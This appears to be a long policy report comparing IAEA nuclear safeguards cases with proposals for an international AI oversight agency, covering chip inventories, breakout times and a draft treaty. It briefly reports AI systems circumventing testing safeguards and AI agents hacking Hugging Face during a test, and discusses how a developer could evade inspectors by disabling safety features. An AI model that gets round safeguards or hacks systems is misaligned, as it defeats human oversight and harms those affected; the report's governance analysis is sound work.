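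The agency uncovered Egypt's violations after safeguards staff noticed that Egyptian scientists had published papers on work that Egypt had never reported. Egypt had failed to declare 67 kilograms of a uranium compound, some fuel rods enriched to 10 percent, and experiments between 1990 and 2003 in which scientists irradiated uranium and thorium and then dissolved them. Egypt said it had not understood its obligations. ElBaradei, who was Egyptian, blamed sloppiness and weak oversight.

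The Board did not pass a resolution in either case. Its chair, summing up the discussion, called South Korea's failures a matter "of serious concern", and the inspectors continued their work. By 2007 the agency could conclude that all of South Korea's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

Egypt's case was resolved less completely. In 2007 and 2008 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium at the same research centre. Egypt suggested that contaminated shipping containers had brought them in. The IAEA declared the earlier questions closed in its report for 2008, but in late 2010 Olli Heinonen, who had just retired as head of safeguards, still considered the particles unexplained.

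### The charge of selective treatment

Iran has long complained that the Board treats states differently depending on their allies. Goldschmidt, who was head of safeguards during both investigations, largely agrees about South Korea and says political considerations "played a dominant role". South Korea was taking part in the talks on North Korea's weapons. It would also have been awkward for the Board to find an American ally in noncompliance when it had not yet done so for Iran, whose conduct was much worse.

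The US government was divided. According to Findlay, State Department officials who dealt with Korea did not want an ally treated like Iran, while John Bolton, the senior arms control official, suggested reporting South Korea to the Security Council. Some suspected Bolton of wanting a precedent to use against Iran. In the end, the American ambassador told the Board that the violation was not worth reporting. The Board therefore had a precedent for leniency when it considered Egypt's case three months later.

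The Board's stated reasons are not very consistent with its own history. It noted that the quantities in South Korea were small and that the government had cooperated. The same was true of Romania, which the Board had reported because of a tenth of a gram of plutonium. Quantity also does not clearly distinguish Egypt's case from Iran's, since Iran's undeclared experiments also used only hundreds of kilograms of material.

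South Korea and Egypt showed no sign of military involvement or systematic concealment, which was a better reason to treat them differently from Iran. That justifies a milder response, but the Board could have responded mildly and still found a breach, by reporting it for information only. Goldschmidt wanted the Board to do this retroactively for both countries.

There is, however, an argument for leniency. South Korea lobbied hard against a referral because it did not want to be grouped with North Korea and Iran, so even a mild one would have hurt it. Another government that discovers old experiments while preparing its first Additional Protocol declaration might leave them out if it expects the Board to report it to the Security Council.

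### Syria's destroyed reactor

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a large building at Al-Kibar, near the Euphrates in Syria's eastern province of Deir ez-Zor. Israel had alerted the United States to the building the year before. Neither government told the IAEA until April 2008, when the United States gave the agency evidence that the building had been a nuclear reactor. ElBaradei complained that the delay made the agency "look like fools".

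Syria let inspectors visit the site for one day in June 2008, after it had cleared the ruins and put up a new building. Samples still contained particles of processed uranium. Syria said the particles had come from Israeli bombs and refused to let the inspectors back.

Special inspections exist for situations like this, but the agency did not ask for one. Heinonen favoured doing so. ElBaradei saw no obvious legal basis, which Findlay calls "odd reasoning" given the evidence. A British government adviser told ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, that he could not "slay too many dragons at once" while Iran's case was open.

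The Secretariat relied on photographs, satellite images and its few samples instead. In May 2011 it concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor similar to North Korea's at Yongbyon. On 9 June the Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to find Syria in noncompliance for building it in secret. Russia said that a building that no longer existed could not threaten international peace. The Security Council took no action. Bruno Pellaud, another former head of safeguards, thought the referral would have been stronger if Syria had first refused a special inspection.

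Israel and the United States never gave the IAEA a chance to stop the reactor. If they had shared their evidence in early 2007, inspectors could have asked to see the building before Israel bombed it. But Syria would probably have stalled, and Israel would have lost the advantage of surprise when the reactor was close to completion. Supporters of the strike can also point out that the Islamic State controlled the area seven years later.

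### What Syria's new government has shown inspectors

Access improved slightly before Bashar al-Assad fell from power in December 2024. Earlier that year his government let inspectors take samples at three places connected with the reactor, and the samples from one of them contained many particles of processed natural uranium, according to the Arms Control Association (2025). In June 2025 the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, promised unrestricted access.

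On 17 July 2026 Syria wrote to the agency to disclose a store of nuclear material, and Rafael Grossi visited it a month later. Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026) reports that inspectors visited the reactor site during excavation, the uranium store outside Damascus, and a place holding large quantities of graphite, which this type of reactor needs. The agency also established that Syria had built a plant to make the reactor's fuel, according to ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026).

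Inspectors counted about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal in the store, most of it already made into fuel rods, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board resolves issues over past Syrian nuclear activities*. That is about seven significant quantities and far more than the "several tons" Grossi first mentioned. The uranium had been in the country without the agency's knowledge since Assad's time. Murphy (2026), in *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*, reports that Grossi said the reactor had been "almost completed" and was well suited to making weapons material, but that the former government's intentions "cannot be judged".

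The uranium is staying in Syria under IAEA cameras. On 9 September the Board resolved, with no member objecting, that Syria was no longer in noncompliance. Britain's representative said the agency should still find out where the material came from (Farrey (2026), in *Syria*), and the European Union urged Syria to bring an Additional Protocol into force without delay (*EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)*, 2026).

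### The eight cases side by side

The table counts from when the agency or the public first learned of the breach. Iran's row covers only its first finding and referral.

| State | Who first exposed the breach | Time to the Board's finding | Time to referral | What the Security Council did | The programme ten years after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Inspectors under Council orders, helped by foreign intelligence and a defector, 1991 | About 2 months | About 2 months | Tightened the inspections it had already imposed and kept the embargo | Dismantled, but with no Council inspections since 1998 |
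| Romania | Its own new government, 1992 | About 2 months | About 2 months | Nothing | None |
| North Korea | IAEA sampling, 1992 | Under a year | Under a year | Called on it to comply; no sanctions until 2006 | Plutonium freeze collapsing; first bomb test in 2006 |
| Iran | An exile group, 2002 | About 3 years | About 3½ years | Six resolutions, four of them with new sanctions | Much larger, and enriching to 20 percent |
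| Libya | Libya, with the United States and Britain, 2003 | Under 3 months | Under 3 months | Welcomed its cooperation | Dismantled |
| South Korea | Its own government, 2004 | No finding | No referral | Not involved | Undeclared experiments ended |
| Egypt | IAEA staff, from published papers, 2004 | No finding | No referral | Not involved | No known weapons work |
| Syria | Israeli and American intelligence, 2008 | About 3 years | About 3 years | Nothing | Reactor not rebuilt, uranium still hidden |

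The Board acted fastest when nobody disputed the facts. Iraq, Romania and Libya had all admitted to secret work before the vote. Iran and Syria denied wrongdoing, and the Board took about three years to reach each finding. A quick finding is therefore partly a sign that the state has already admitted what it did.

### Detection and the veto

Better detection does not explain which programmes stopped. The IAEA's ordinary work first exposed only two of the eight programmes, North Korea's and Egypt's. The evidence against North Korea was the best the agency has produced without help from the Security Council, yet North Korea is the only one of the eight states that built a bomb. Romania, Libya and South Korea stopped after reporting themselves, but governments that do so have usually already decided to stop.

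Detection has more effect on how far a programme gets before anyone can respond. Iraq had thousands of people working on its programme by the time inspectors understood what it was, and Syria had nearly finished a reactor. South Korea's case is the most encouraging, because the Additional Protocol required the government to describe its research in detail, and the government found the laser work while doing so.

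Whether a state has a friend among the permanent members explains the Council's behaviour well. Iraq had no protector in 1991 and faced the harshest measures. China softened the response to North Korea, and China and Russia softened the response to Iran. Russia opposed any action on Syria. A powerful friend can also help earlier, at the Board, as the United States did for South Korea.

This explanation fits what happened to the programmes less well. Between 2006 and 2010 Russia and China voted for every round of sanctions on Iran, but the number of centrifuges at Natanz grew more than tenfold. Syria had Russia's protection but never rebuilt its reactor.

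### Rewards and force

States have usually given something up when they expected something in return. Libya did so to end its isolation. North Korea froze its plutonium plants for fuel oil and the promise of reactors, and Iran removed most of its centrifuges for sanctions relief. The North Korean and Iranian deals lasted only about as long as the benefits did, which suggests that the benefits have to continue for the restraint to last.

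Libya's bargain is now harder to repeat. In 2011 rebels with NATO air support overthrew and killed its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea's foreign ministry said the West had coaxed Libya into disarming and then attacked it. Libya also had less to lose than North Korea or Iran, because it was giving up crates of imported parts rather than a working enrichment plant.

Iraq is the exception, because it lost its programme and got very little in return. Even after Saddam Hussein's fall, the Council did not lift the last weapons-related restrictions until December 2010, after Amano had written to it praising Iraq's cooperation. Findlay notes that the IAEA has no set procedure for declaring a state back in compliance. Without one, a government has less reason to cooperate because it cannot tell how its case would end.

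The threat of force also has a mixed record. It got inspectors back into Iraq in 2002. Libyan envoys approached Britain in March 2003, as the United States was about to invade Iraq, though Libya had been trying to get sanctions lifted since the 1990s. North Korea, which could threaten Seoul in return, kept its nuclear plants.

Bombing worked best in Syria, where the effort depended on one conspicuous building that would have been hard to replace. But it also made the truth harder to find. In *Iran Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026), Iran's delegation to the IAEA claims that a senior agency official acknowledged this in a briefing on Syria that September. Iran has an interest in making this point, but it is plausible, because Syria used the attack to explain away the uranium particles and cleared the wreckage before inspectors arrived. Still, Assad was also hiding 73 tonnes of uranium, so he would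 have had reason to keep inspectors out even without the bombing.

Syria again faced both a threat of force and a reward in 2026. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Syria disclosed the uranium after Israel warned that it would bomb the store if nobody secured it. Axios gives credit to American diplomacy with Israel and Syria. The EU had fully restored its cooperation agreement with Syria in May, two months before the disclosure.

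A change of government may matter more than any of these. New leaders in Romania and Syria opened the files because the secrets were their predecessors', and Iraq's last disputes ended only after Saddam Hussein lost power. This offers little guidance for policy, since the agency cannot replace a government, and the outside powers that replaced Iraq's did so over weapons that no longer existed.

### What eight cases cannot settle

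Four factors, each present or absent, can combine in sixteen ways, and eight states can cover at most half of those combinations. They cover fewer because the factors tend to occur together. Libya, for example, faced an American army nearby and received an attractive offer in the same year. Determining which persuaded it would require a similar state that received only the offer, and the table doesn't include one.

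The cases also influenced one another. Khan's network supplied Libya, Iran and North Korea. The Board spared Egypt partly because it had spared South Korea, and Libya's leaders had watched what happened to Iraq. Because the eight cases are linked, they provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases would.

These cases rule out some simple claims. Early detection and a prompt referral did not guarantee success in North Korea, and Libya's weapons programme ended without new Council sanctions. The table is not enough to determine whether rewards generally work better than threats, or whether Iran would have stopped if Russia and China had backed an oil embargo.

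### Whether safeguards deter states that never try

All eight states are in the table because something went wrong. If inspections persuade a government not to start a weapons programme, there is no violation or vote to record, so that kind of success is invisible. This is the main reply to people who judge the agency by Iraq, North Korea and Iran.

The eight are about 4 percent of the states that joined the NPT as countries without nuclear weapons. That figure is a weak measure of deterrence because most of the others have probably never wanted a bomb and would have behaved the same way without inspectors. Some may also have cheated without anyone noticing. Iraq would have counted as a success in 1990, and Syria in 2006.

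Researchers have tried to correct for this. *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Fuhrmann and Lupu, 2016) accounted for states with no interest in a bomb being more likely to join the NPT, and still found that members were less likely to pursue one. Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) examined data from 1950 to 2000 and found that since the late 1970s American sanctions had failed to stop programmes already under way but had deterred other states from starting. Governments that depended on the United States could foresee the harm and did not start programmes. Sanctions looked useless because the states that went ahead were the isolated ones that sanctions hurt least.

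Neither study isolates the effect of inspections. A state that joins the NPT makes a promise, admits inspectors and exposes itself to penalties all at once, so researchers can't easily tell which of these restrains it. Inspectors matter in Miller's argument because a government fears sanctions only if it expects to be caught, but foreign intelligence agencies can catch it too. At most, the research supports the conclusion that the whole arrangement has probably discouraged some states, mainly those with a lot to lose.

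Afina and Lewis (2023) go further in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a comment for the British think tank Chatham House. They call the agency "extraordinarily successful" at safeguarding, except in Iraq in the late 1980s. They write that it has discovered several cases of noncompliance and, except in North Korea, has contributed significantly to reversing them, "including thus far in Iran".

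Afina and Lewis offer this as a judgement, without a study behind it, and parts of it are too generous. Iran had been enriching uranium to 60 percent for two years when they wrote. Inspectors also missed Libya's purchases, which British and American negotiators ended, and Syria's reactor, which Israeli aircraft destroyed. But Afina and Lewis are right that only one of the eight states went on to build a bomb. The agency probably contributed most to that outcome in South Korea and Egypt, where its inspectors uncovered more than either government had first admitted and the undeclared work ended without the Security Council's involvement.

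## Proposals for an AI agency modelled on the IAEA

In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), three founders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. An international authority would oversee every project above a certain level of capability or computing power and leave smaller projects alone. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely a company deployed a system.

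The founders did not want the authority to try to stop superintelligence. They thought stopping it would require "something like a global surveillance regime" and might still fail. They suggested that governments or companies could agree to limit how fast AI capability grew each year, with the authority backing the limit.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres also proposed an agency like the IAEA in 2023, according to Afina and Lewis. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, later cited the IAEA as an example to follow, as Horowitz and Kahn (2025) note in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*.

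### The calls of September 2026

Heads of government took up the idea at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. Finland and Norway led more than 20 countries in a joint appeal, published by the President of the Republic of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It cites recent cases of AI systems circumventing testing safeguards. The leaders wanted mandatory testing of the most advanced models and possibly an international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). They also wanted countries to share incident reports, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

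*The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, proposed a "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. Ivonne A-Baki, a candidate to succeed António Guterres as UN secretary-general, wanted governments to regulate AI as they do nuclear weapons and said the United States and China had to reach an agreement. According to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), she admitted that the Security Council's paralysis was a problem but did not commit to changing which countries hold a veto.

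The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Security Council that week. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents, measures weaker than the authority OpenAI had described in 2023. President Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026).

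### Reporting and halting

Most of these proposals describe a body that would set standards, gather facts and report them. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, writes in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that such a body would need access to the largest data centres and their supply chains, and that nearly every government would have to trust it to care only about the facts.

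A body expected to halt development would have a harder job. In the "Island model" proposed by Ian Hogarth, who chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute, a single international laboratory would do all research on superintelligence in a secure facility, and governments would prohibit it everywhere else. Wasil (2024) points out in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* that someone would then have to find unauthorized projects. A reporting body could still be useful if it missed a secret data centre, but one such centre might defeat the purpose of a ban.

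The most direct demand for a halt in September 2026 came from Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. He asked every country to stop the most dangerous work within its own borders, particularly on AI systems that improve themselves. His plan involved no international agency. Countries would license AI companies and bar those that broke the rules from their markets. National governments can enforce such rules with police and courts, which the IAEA lacks. However, the plan depends on the countries where the leading companies work, and the US government opposed international control.

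### What inspectors would check

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, takes no position on whether an AI agency should exist. Instead, the study goes through 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states, looks for an equivalent of each one for AI, and judges how practical it would be. Krawec discusses three in detail:

- **A database of public information.** The IAEA's system collects news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day and tags them by country and facility. Analysts then confirm or discard each item. Krawec rates an AI version as highly feasible, because independent researchers could build one without anyone's permission.
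- **Voluntary reports.** Some states tell the IAEA more than they have to, for instance about uranium ore exports. AI companies already publish descriptions of new models and could add their computing use, safety test results and known cases of misuse. Krawec rates this as moderately feasible, since companies can refuse.
- **Hardware inventories.** Nuclear plants list all their material for the IAEA. A data centre could confidentially list its chips, servers, memory, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec rates this as the least feasible of the three, because it needs an agency with the power to demand the lists.

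The easiest tool to build is therefore the one that depends least on an agency. The inventory is closest to the core of nuclear safeguards, and it would be the starting point for most of the other checks. If an agency controlled computing power the way the IAEA controls nuclear material, the main steps might look like this:

| Step | Uranium and plutonium | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Declare | Stocks, and the design of each plant | Chips and other hardware at each data centre |
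| Count | Weigh the material and compare it with the accounts | Check serial numbers against sales and delivery records |
| Seal | Tags and cameras on stored material | Tags on chips in storage, tamper-proof hardware for chips in use |
| Sample | Wipe surfaces for particles | No physical equivalent; check computer logs, repeat part of a calculation or test the finished model |
| Inspect | Visit agreed points in a plant | Visit data centres and examine software as well as machines |
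| Watch from outside | Satellite images and published sources | The same, with attention to electricity use and heat |

### Where a chip count works

Counting chips would in some ways be easier than counting nuclear material. Suppose a data centre starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 20,000 and scraps 5,000. Inspectors should find 115,000. If they find 114,200, 800 are missing, and the operator cannot blame measurement error the way the operator of a large reprocessing plant could.

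It is harder to say what the 800 missing chips could do, because that depends on how long they run. Suppose governments banned the use of more than 10²⁶ calculations to train an AI model. A chip that sustains 400 trillion calculations a second does about 1.3 × 10²² in a year. Reaching the limit would therefore take about 8,000 chips for a year, 96,000 for a month, or the missing 800 for ten years. An agency could not define a "significant quantity" of chips without also saying how long the owner might run them.

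Better software would make even that definition outdated. If programmers found a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the calculations, the 800 chips could do it in a year, and the run would be legal because it would fall below the limit. The IAEA has used the same figure of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 since 1977, but an AI agency would have to keep lowering its threshold, bringing more companies and universities under inspection each time.

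### Where it does not

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file and suitable computers can run it. A model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each would fit on a portable drive. An inventory can reveal that uranium has been stolen because some is missing, but it would not reveal the theft of a model, because copying the file leaves the original in place. Inspectors confirmed that Iran had shipped out its uranium, but they could not confirm that a company had given up a forbidden model, because another copy might exist anywhere.

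The lack of a physical trace is also a serious problem for AI inspections. Afina and Lewis stress that nuclear materials have unique signatures, which inspectors can detect in tiny amounts. Swabbing a chip would not show whether it had been used to train a dangerous model or to forecast the weather. Electricity use and heat would show that a data centre was busy, but not what it was doing. To find that out, inspectors would need access to the software, which contains companies' most valuable secrets. Krawec mentions tamper-proof chips and cryptographic signatures as possible technical aids.

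A chip's purpose is also harder to judge than uranium's. Uranium enriched to 60 percent has few civilian uses, so a large stock of it is suspicious in itself. But the same AI chips can run a customer service chatbot, help design medicines or train a forbidden model, so hardly any declaration would look suspicious.

### The case against the nuclear analogy

Horowitz and Kahn base their objection on these differences. They argue that the nuclear system is essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition, but Horowitz and Kahn see no equivalent in AI. Chips come closest, yet smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of advanced ones into China despite American controls, and Chinese manufacturers have a strong incentive to catch up. Restrictions may therefore slow the technology's spread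 but cannot prevent it.

They also point out that one crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, whereas a slightly better AI model is only slightly more useful. If free models a little behind the best are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, controlling the best ones will not prevent most of the harm. The evidence so far supports this part of their argument, since the leading free models are only some months behind the best.

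The argument is less persuasive against a body meant to stop the most advanced work. Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, which would make it more like nuclear weapons, but they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. People who want a halt are worried about that possibility, and they might accept the spread of today's models to prevent it.

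Afina and Lewis wrote in 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, and feared that the nuclear comparison was distracting from harms already happening. In the summer of 2026, however, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test. Aguirre reports that a UN-backed scientific panel then warned that safeguards were "unravelling". The incident makes loss of control harder to dismiss as hypothetical, though it does not prove that AI could destroy humanity.

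Both pairs of critics would copy other institutions instead. Afina and Lewis suggest releasing AI products in stages, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines, and creating an international body to assess the evidence, like the UN's climate panel. Horowitz and Kahn prefer standards bodies such as the one for civil aviation. These models would suit the common testing rules that leaders asked for in September 2026, but none of them was designed to search for a secret project.

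Wasil's objection that enforcement depends on the most powerful governments would apply even if the technical problems were solved. Wasil finds this weakness at both the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The latter has stronger inspection rights, and its inspectors can in principle demand access to a suspected site at 12 hours' notice, but Russia still shielded Syria in the Security Council.

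The IAEA mainly inspects countries without nuclear weapons, but an AI agency would face a difficulty earlier because it would need to start with the United States and China, where most of the leading AI companies are.

Wasil still supports international agreements, but wants them to give a joint laboratory time for safety research rather than delay advanced AI forever. That goal is easier to meet, because an agreement could achieve it even if it broke down after 10 or 20 years.

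### Whether chips are easier to watch than uranium

Brundage thinks the comparison between nuclear material and computing power is better than many people believe, and that chips are much easier to monitor than nuclear material. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced chips, and it depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. By contrast, nine countries already have nuclear weapons.

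The comparison is inexact, but the history of nuclear programmes supports the point. Iraq built its own equipment for separating uranium, and North Korea built its own reactor. Few if any states could make leading AI chips without foreign machines. Chips also go out of date within years, while enriched uranium stays usable almost indefinitely, so an agency that monitored new production would gradually learn where most of the useful chips were.

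Horowitz and Kahn expect the same two companies' dominance to be temporary. They and Brundage may both be right, but over different periods. An agency founded soon could start with good records of who had bought which chips. One founded after several countries had their own chip industries would face a problem closer to the IAEA's difficulty with centrifuges that countries build themselves.

Brundage also thinks such an agency could probably track the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models, because each requires billions of dollars. The top hundred would be much harder to track, and the top thousand harder still.

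### Grossi's own view

Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, does not want his agency or any other body to govern AI, at least on a broad scale. In July 2026 he told RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, that he was "not a big supporter" of what some people call AI governance. He said the world of algorithms was so complex that it was almost impossible to follow what was happening in Russia, China and the United States, and asked how anyone could put all of that in one bag and pretend to manage it.

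RIA Novosti presented this as opposition to global control of AI, but Grossi also called for a practical approach based on common criteria. He wanted to work with the leading companies to get minimum guarantees, as the IAEA works with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. He said he was generally optimistic about AI.

His objection is strongest against an agency that tried to supervise algorithms. It applies less to one that only counted chips, since the IAEA can weigh a country's plutonium without understanding everything that country's physicists are doing. But such an agency would learn little about how the chips were used.

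### Approaching a dangerous capability lawfully

Even perfect verification of declared uses would leave the same gap as IAEA safeguards, which allow Japan to hold plutonium under inspection. An AI agency with similar rules could confirm that all of a company's chips were being used as declared while the company trained a series of permitted models, each more capable than the last.

A company with 100,000 chips could declare a training run that stops at 90 percent of the earlier limit of 10²⁶ calculations, and inspectors would find everything in order. If the company then continued the run, it would cross the limit in about three days. It would already have legally acquired the chips, the data, the staff and a nearly finished model.

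OpenAI's 2023 plan would have had this problem at its lower boundary, because projects just below the threshold would escape licences and audits. The plan's yearly limit on growth is a possible remedy. Like the caps on Iran's centrifuges in the 2015 deal, it would restrict how close anyone could get to the threshold, as well as what they did after reaching it. But it would be much harder to agree on, since it would restrain companies that had done nothing wrong.

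### How short an AI breakout could be

Even the shortest nuclear breakout times are measured in days, because centrifuges take time to enrich uranium. Brundage thinks that for some important changes in AI the equivalent could be hours, minutes or even seconds.

The decisive step might be a change to software on machines that are already running. Brundage gives the example of a company that is automating its AI research and finds that a critical safety feature is slowing the work. The company could switch the feature off without buying chips or constructing a building, so there would be no delivery to trace and nothing new for a satellite to photograph. Inspectors who had approved the system that morning would not know it had changed.

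Brundage does not claim that the very short estimates are certain, and allows that the most dangerous activities may take months. Training a large new model still takes time and a lot of electricity. The short estimates apply to a company or state that already has a powerful system and only has to remove a restriction, so the short times are another consequence of letting it get that close.

One answer might be to have trusted AI systems audit continuously. Brundage raises this possibility but says nobody knows how well it would work or for which risks. It would also make it harder to follow a principle Grossi stated elsewhere in the RIA Novosti interview, that people must make the final decision, because software could raise an alarm within seconds and officials would need longer than that just to read it.

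## How an AI agency could act on a violation

Even if an AI agency detected a violation within seconds, somebody would still have to declare it a violation and act on it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, have drafted a treaty that covers both steps. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, a limit that at least 50 models had passed by mid-2025, and require approval for smaller runs above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it at a declared and monitored site.

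### Who decides that a state has broken the rules

An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. A state that suspected another of a violation would notify that state, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then order an inspection, and the accused state would have to open the site within 24 hours. If the council found a violation, it could demand extra monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force.

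These deadlines are much shorter than the IAEA's, but a data centre with 100,000 chips would pass the 10²⁴ limit in about seven hours if each chip sustained 400 trillion calculations a second. In five days it could do 17 times as many calculations as the limit allows. The draft therefore relies on inspectors and instruments inside the data centres to detect a forbidden run early. Scher and colleagues also set the limit below the level at which they expect models to become dangerous.

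The draft agreement presumes that a developer that exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Nobody has to prove the developer's intent, which avoids the argument over motives that slowed some nuclear cases.

The council's weak point is that it can act only by consensus. The draft makes no exception for an accused member, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues give the two countries this veto because they think no agreement could work without both. The IAEA's Board, by contrast, was able to find Iran in noncompliance over Russian and Chinese objections.

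One remedy would be to deny the accused country a vote. The UN Charter does this when the Security Council votes on the peaceful settlement of a dispute, though not when it votes on sanctions or force. But in a council of two, the accuser could then convict the other member by its own vote. A larger board that voted by majority would be fairer, and the draft allows the council to grow. The United States and China would then have to accept that other countries could outvote them on one of their most valuable industries.

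New START, which limited Russian and American nuclear weapons from 2011, shows what can happen when a treaty between two equals has no neutral body to rule on disputes. A joint commission handled them by consensus. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February. The United States formally accused Russia of noncompliance, but its main response was to withdraw the same access by revoking Russian inspectors' visas. Both governments said they would keep to the limits on warheads, but they could no longer send inspectors to check.

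### Iran's 52 months on an AI timescale

Iran's case took 52 months to get from public disclosure to the first UN sanctions. AI could change a lot during a delay that long. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person would need to do it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of the tasks AI can complete, most of them in software, doubles about every 3.6 months.

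| Stage in Iran's case | Months | Doublings at the AI pace |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure (August 2002) to the IAEA's main report (November 2003) | 15 | 4 |
| Report to noncompliance finding (September 2005) | 22 | 6 |
| Finding to referral (February 2006) | 5 | 1 |
| Referral to first sanctions (December 2006) | 10 | 3 |
| Total | 52 | 14 |

Fourteen doublings multiply the length of a task by about 16,000. If the trend held and a model could do one-hour tasks at the time of disclosure, its successor could do tasks that take eight years of full-time work when the sanctions began.

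The limits would also go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, it would fall more than a hundredfold over 52 months. A model that takes 10²⁴ calculations to train at the start would take fewer than 10²² at the end, so the developer would not have to report the run. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training.

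A longer task is not necessarily a more harmful one, so this comparison does not show that AI would become 16,000 times more dangerous. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the test tasks are self-contained and well specified, unlike most real work. AI models also do worse where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

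The trend might not last four years either, although the measured rate seems fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analyst reanalyzed the data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. Within that margin, Iran's delay would equal 13 to 16 doublings. The task lengths were less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3, but at this pace that error equals only about four months of progress.

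A more basic problem is that METR measured companies that were free to build what they liked. If an agreement were working, a violator might have to hide its work, use fewer chips and do without published research. It would probably progress more slowly, though nobody knows by how much.

The time enforcement takes also depends on more than formal procedures. The IAEA's Statute was the same for North Korea and Iran, but the Security Council acted much sooner on North Korea. In 1993 it passed a resolution only three months after North Korea refused a special inspection, which is less than one doubling. That resolution contained no sanctions, so it is fairer to compare it with the Council's first demand to Iran, in July 2006. The demand to Iran came 47 months after disclosure, while the demand to North Korea came a year after its false declaration.

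A deadline would have forced the Board to vote on Iran sooner, but it might also have ended the European talks that kept Iran's centrifuges idle. An AI council with a five-day deadline could be as slow as the Board if its members preferred to keep talking.

### Penalties that start without a vote

Snapback restored the UN sanctions on Iran because the Security Council did not vote to keep them lifted. An AI agreement could use the same rule. If one member accused another of a violation, chip sales to the accused member would stop after 30 days unless the council voted to continue them. At METR's rate, the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months, so 30 days is about a quarter of a doubling.

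The MIRI draft has no such clause for sanctions, but its rules on permission to use chips work similarly. Inspectors from both the United States and China must approve in writing any training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations before it begins. If the agency's technical staff cannot verify what a data centre is doing, its owner must switch the chips off. A state that shut inspectors out would therefore lose the use of its hardware even if no one had ruled that it broke the agreement. Iran, by contrast, could keep enriching uranium after it restricted inspections in 2021.

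The head of the technical staff could also tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, and the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. But each council member can veto the technical staff's decisions, so the United States or China could cancel an order to switch off its own machines. Removing the veto for shutdown orders would fix this, if both governments would still sign the agreement.

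They have less reason to sign than Russia and China had to accept snapback in 2015, because signing would expose their own companies. Goldschmidt's standing resolutions depended on governments not knowing who would break the rules first. With AI, governments already know where the most important violations could occur. The United States has roughly three-quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters and China has about 15 percent, according to Epoch AI figures cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026).

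Automatic penalties also invite false accusations. If a complaint alone could stop a rival's chip supply, a government might file one during a trade dispute. The agreement could require the technical staff to certify the evidence first, but both governments would then have a strong motive to pressure the staff.

Governments also have to enforce a penalty after it takes effect, but Russia and China have refused to recognize the restored sanctions on Iran. Smaller steps might be easier to enforce than a complete cut-off. For example, a violator could first lose approval for new training runs and keep the right to buy chips if it let inspectors back in.

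### Cutting off chips

Under the MIRI draft, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement, and could sell them chip-making machines only with the agency's authorization. The same controls could be used to punish a member. It would first lose access to new chips, then to spare parts, repairs and software support for the chips it already had.

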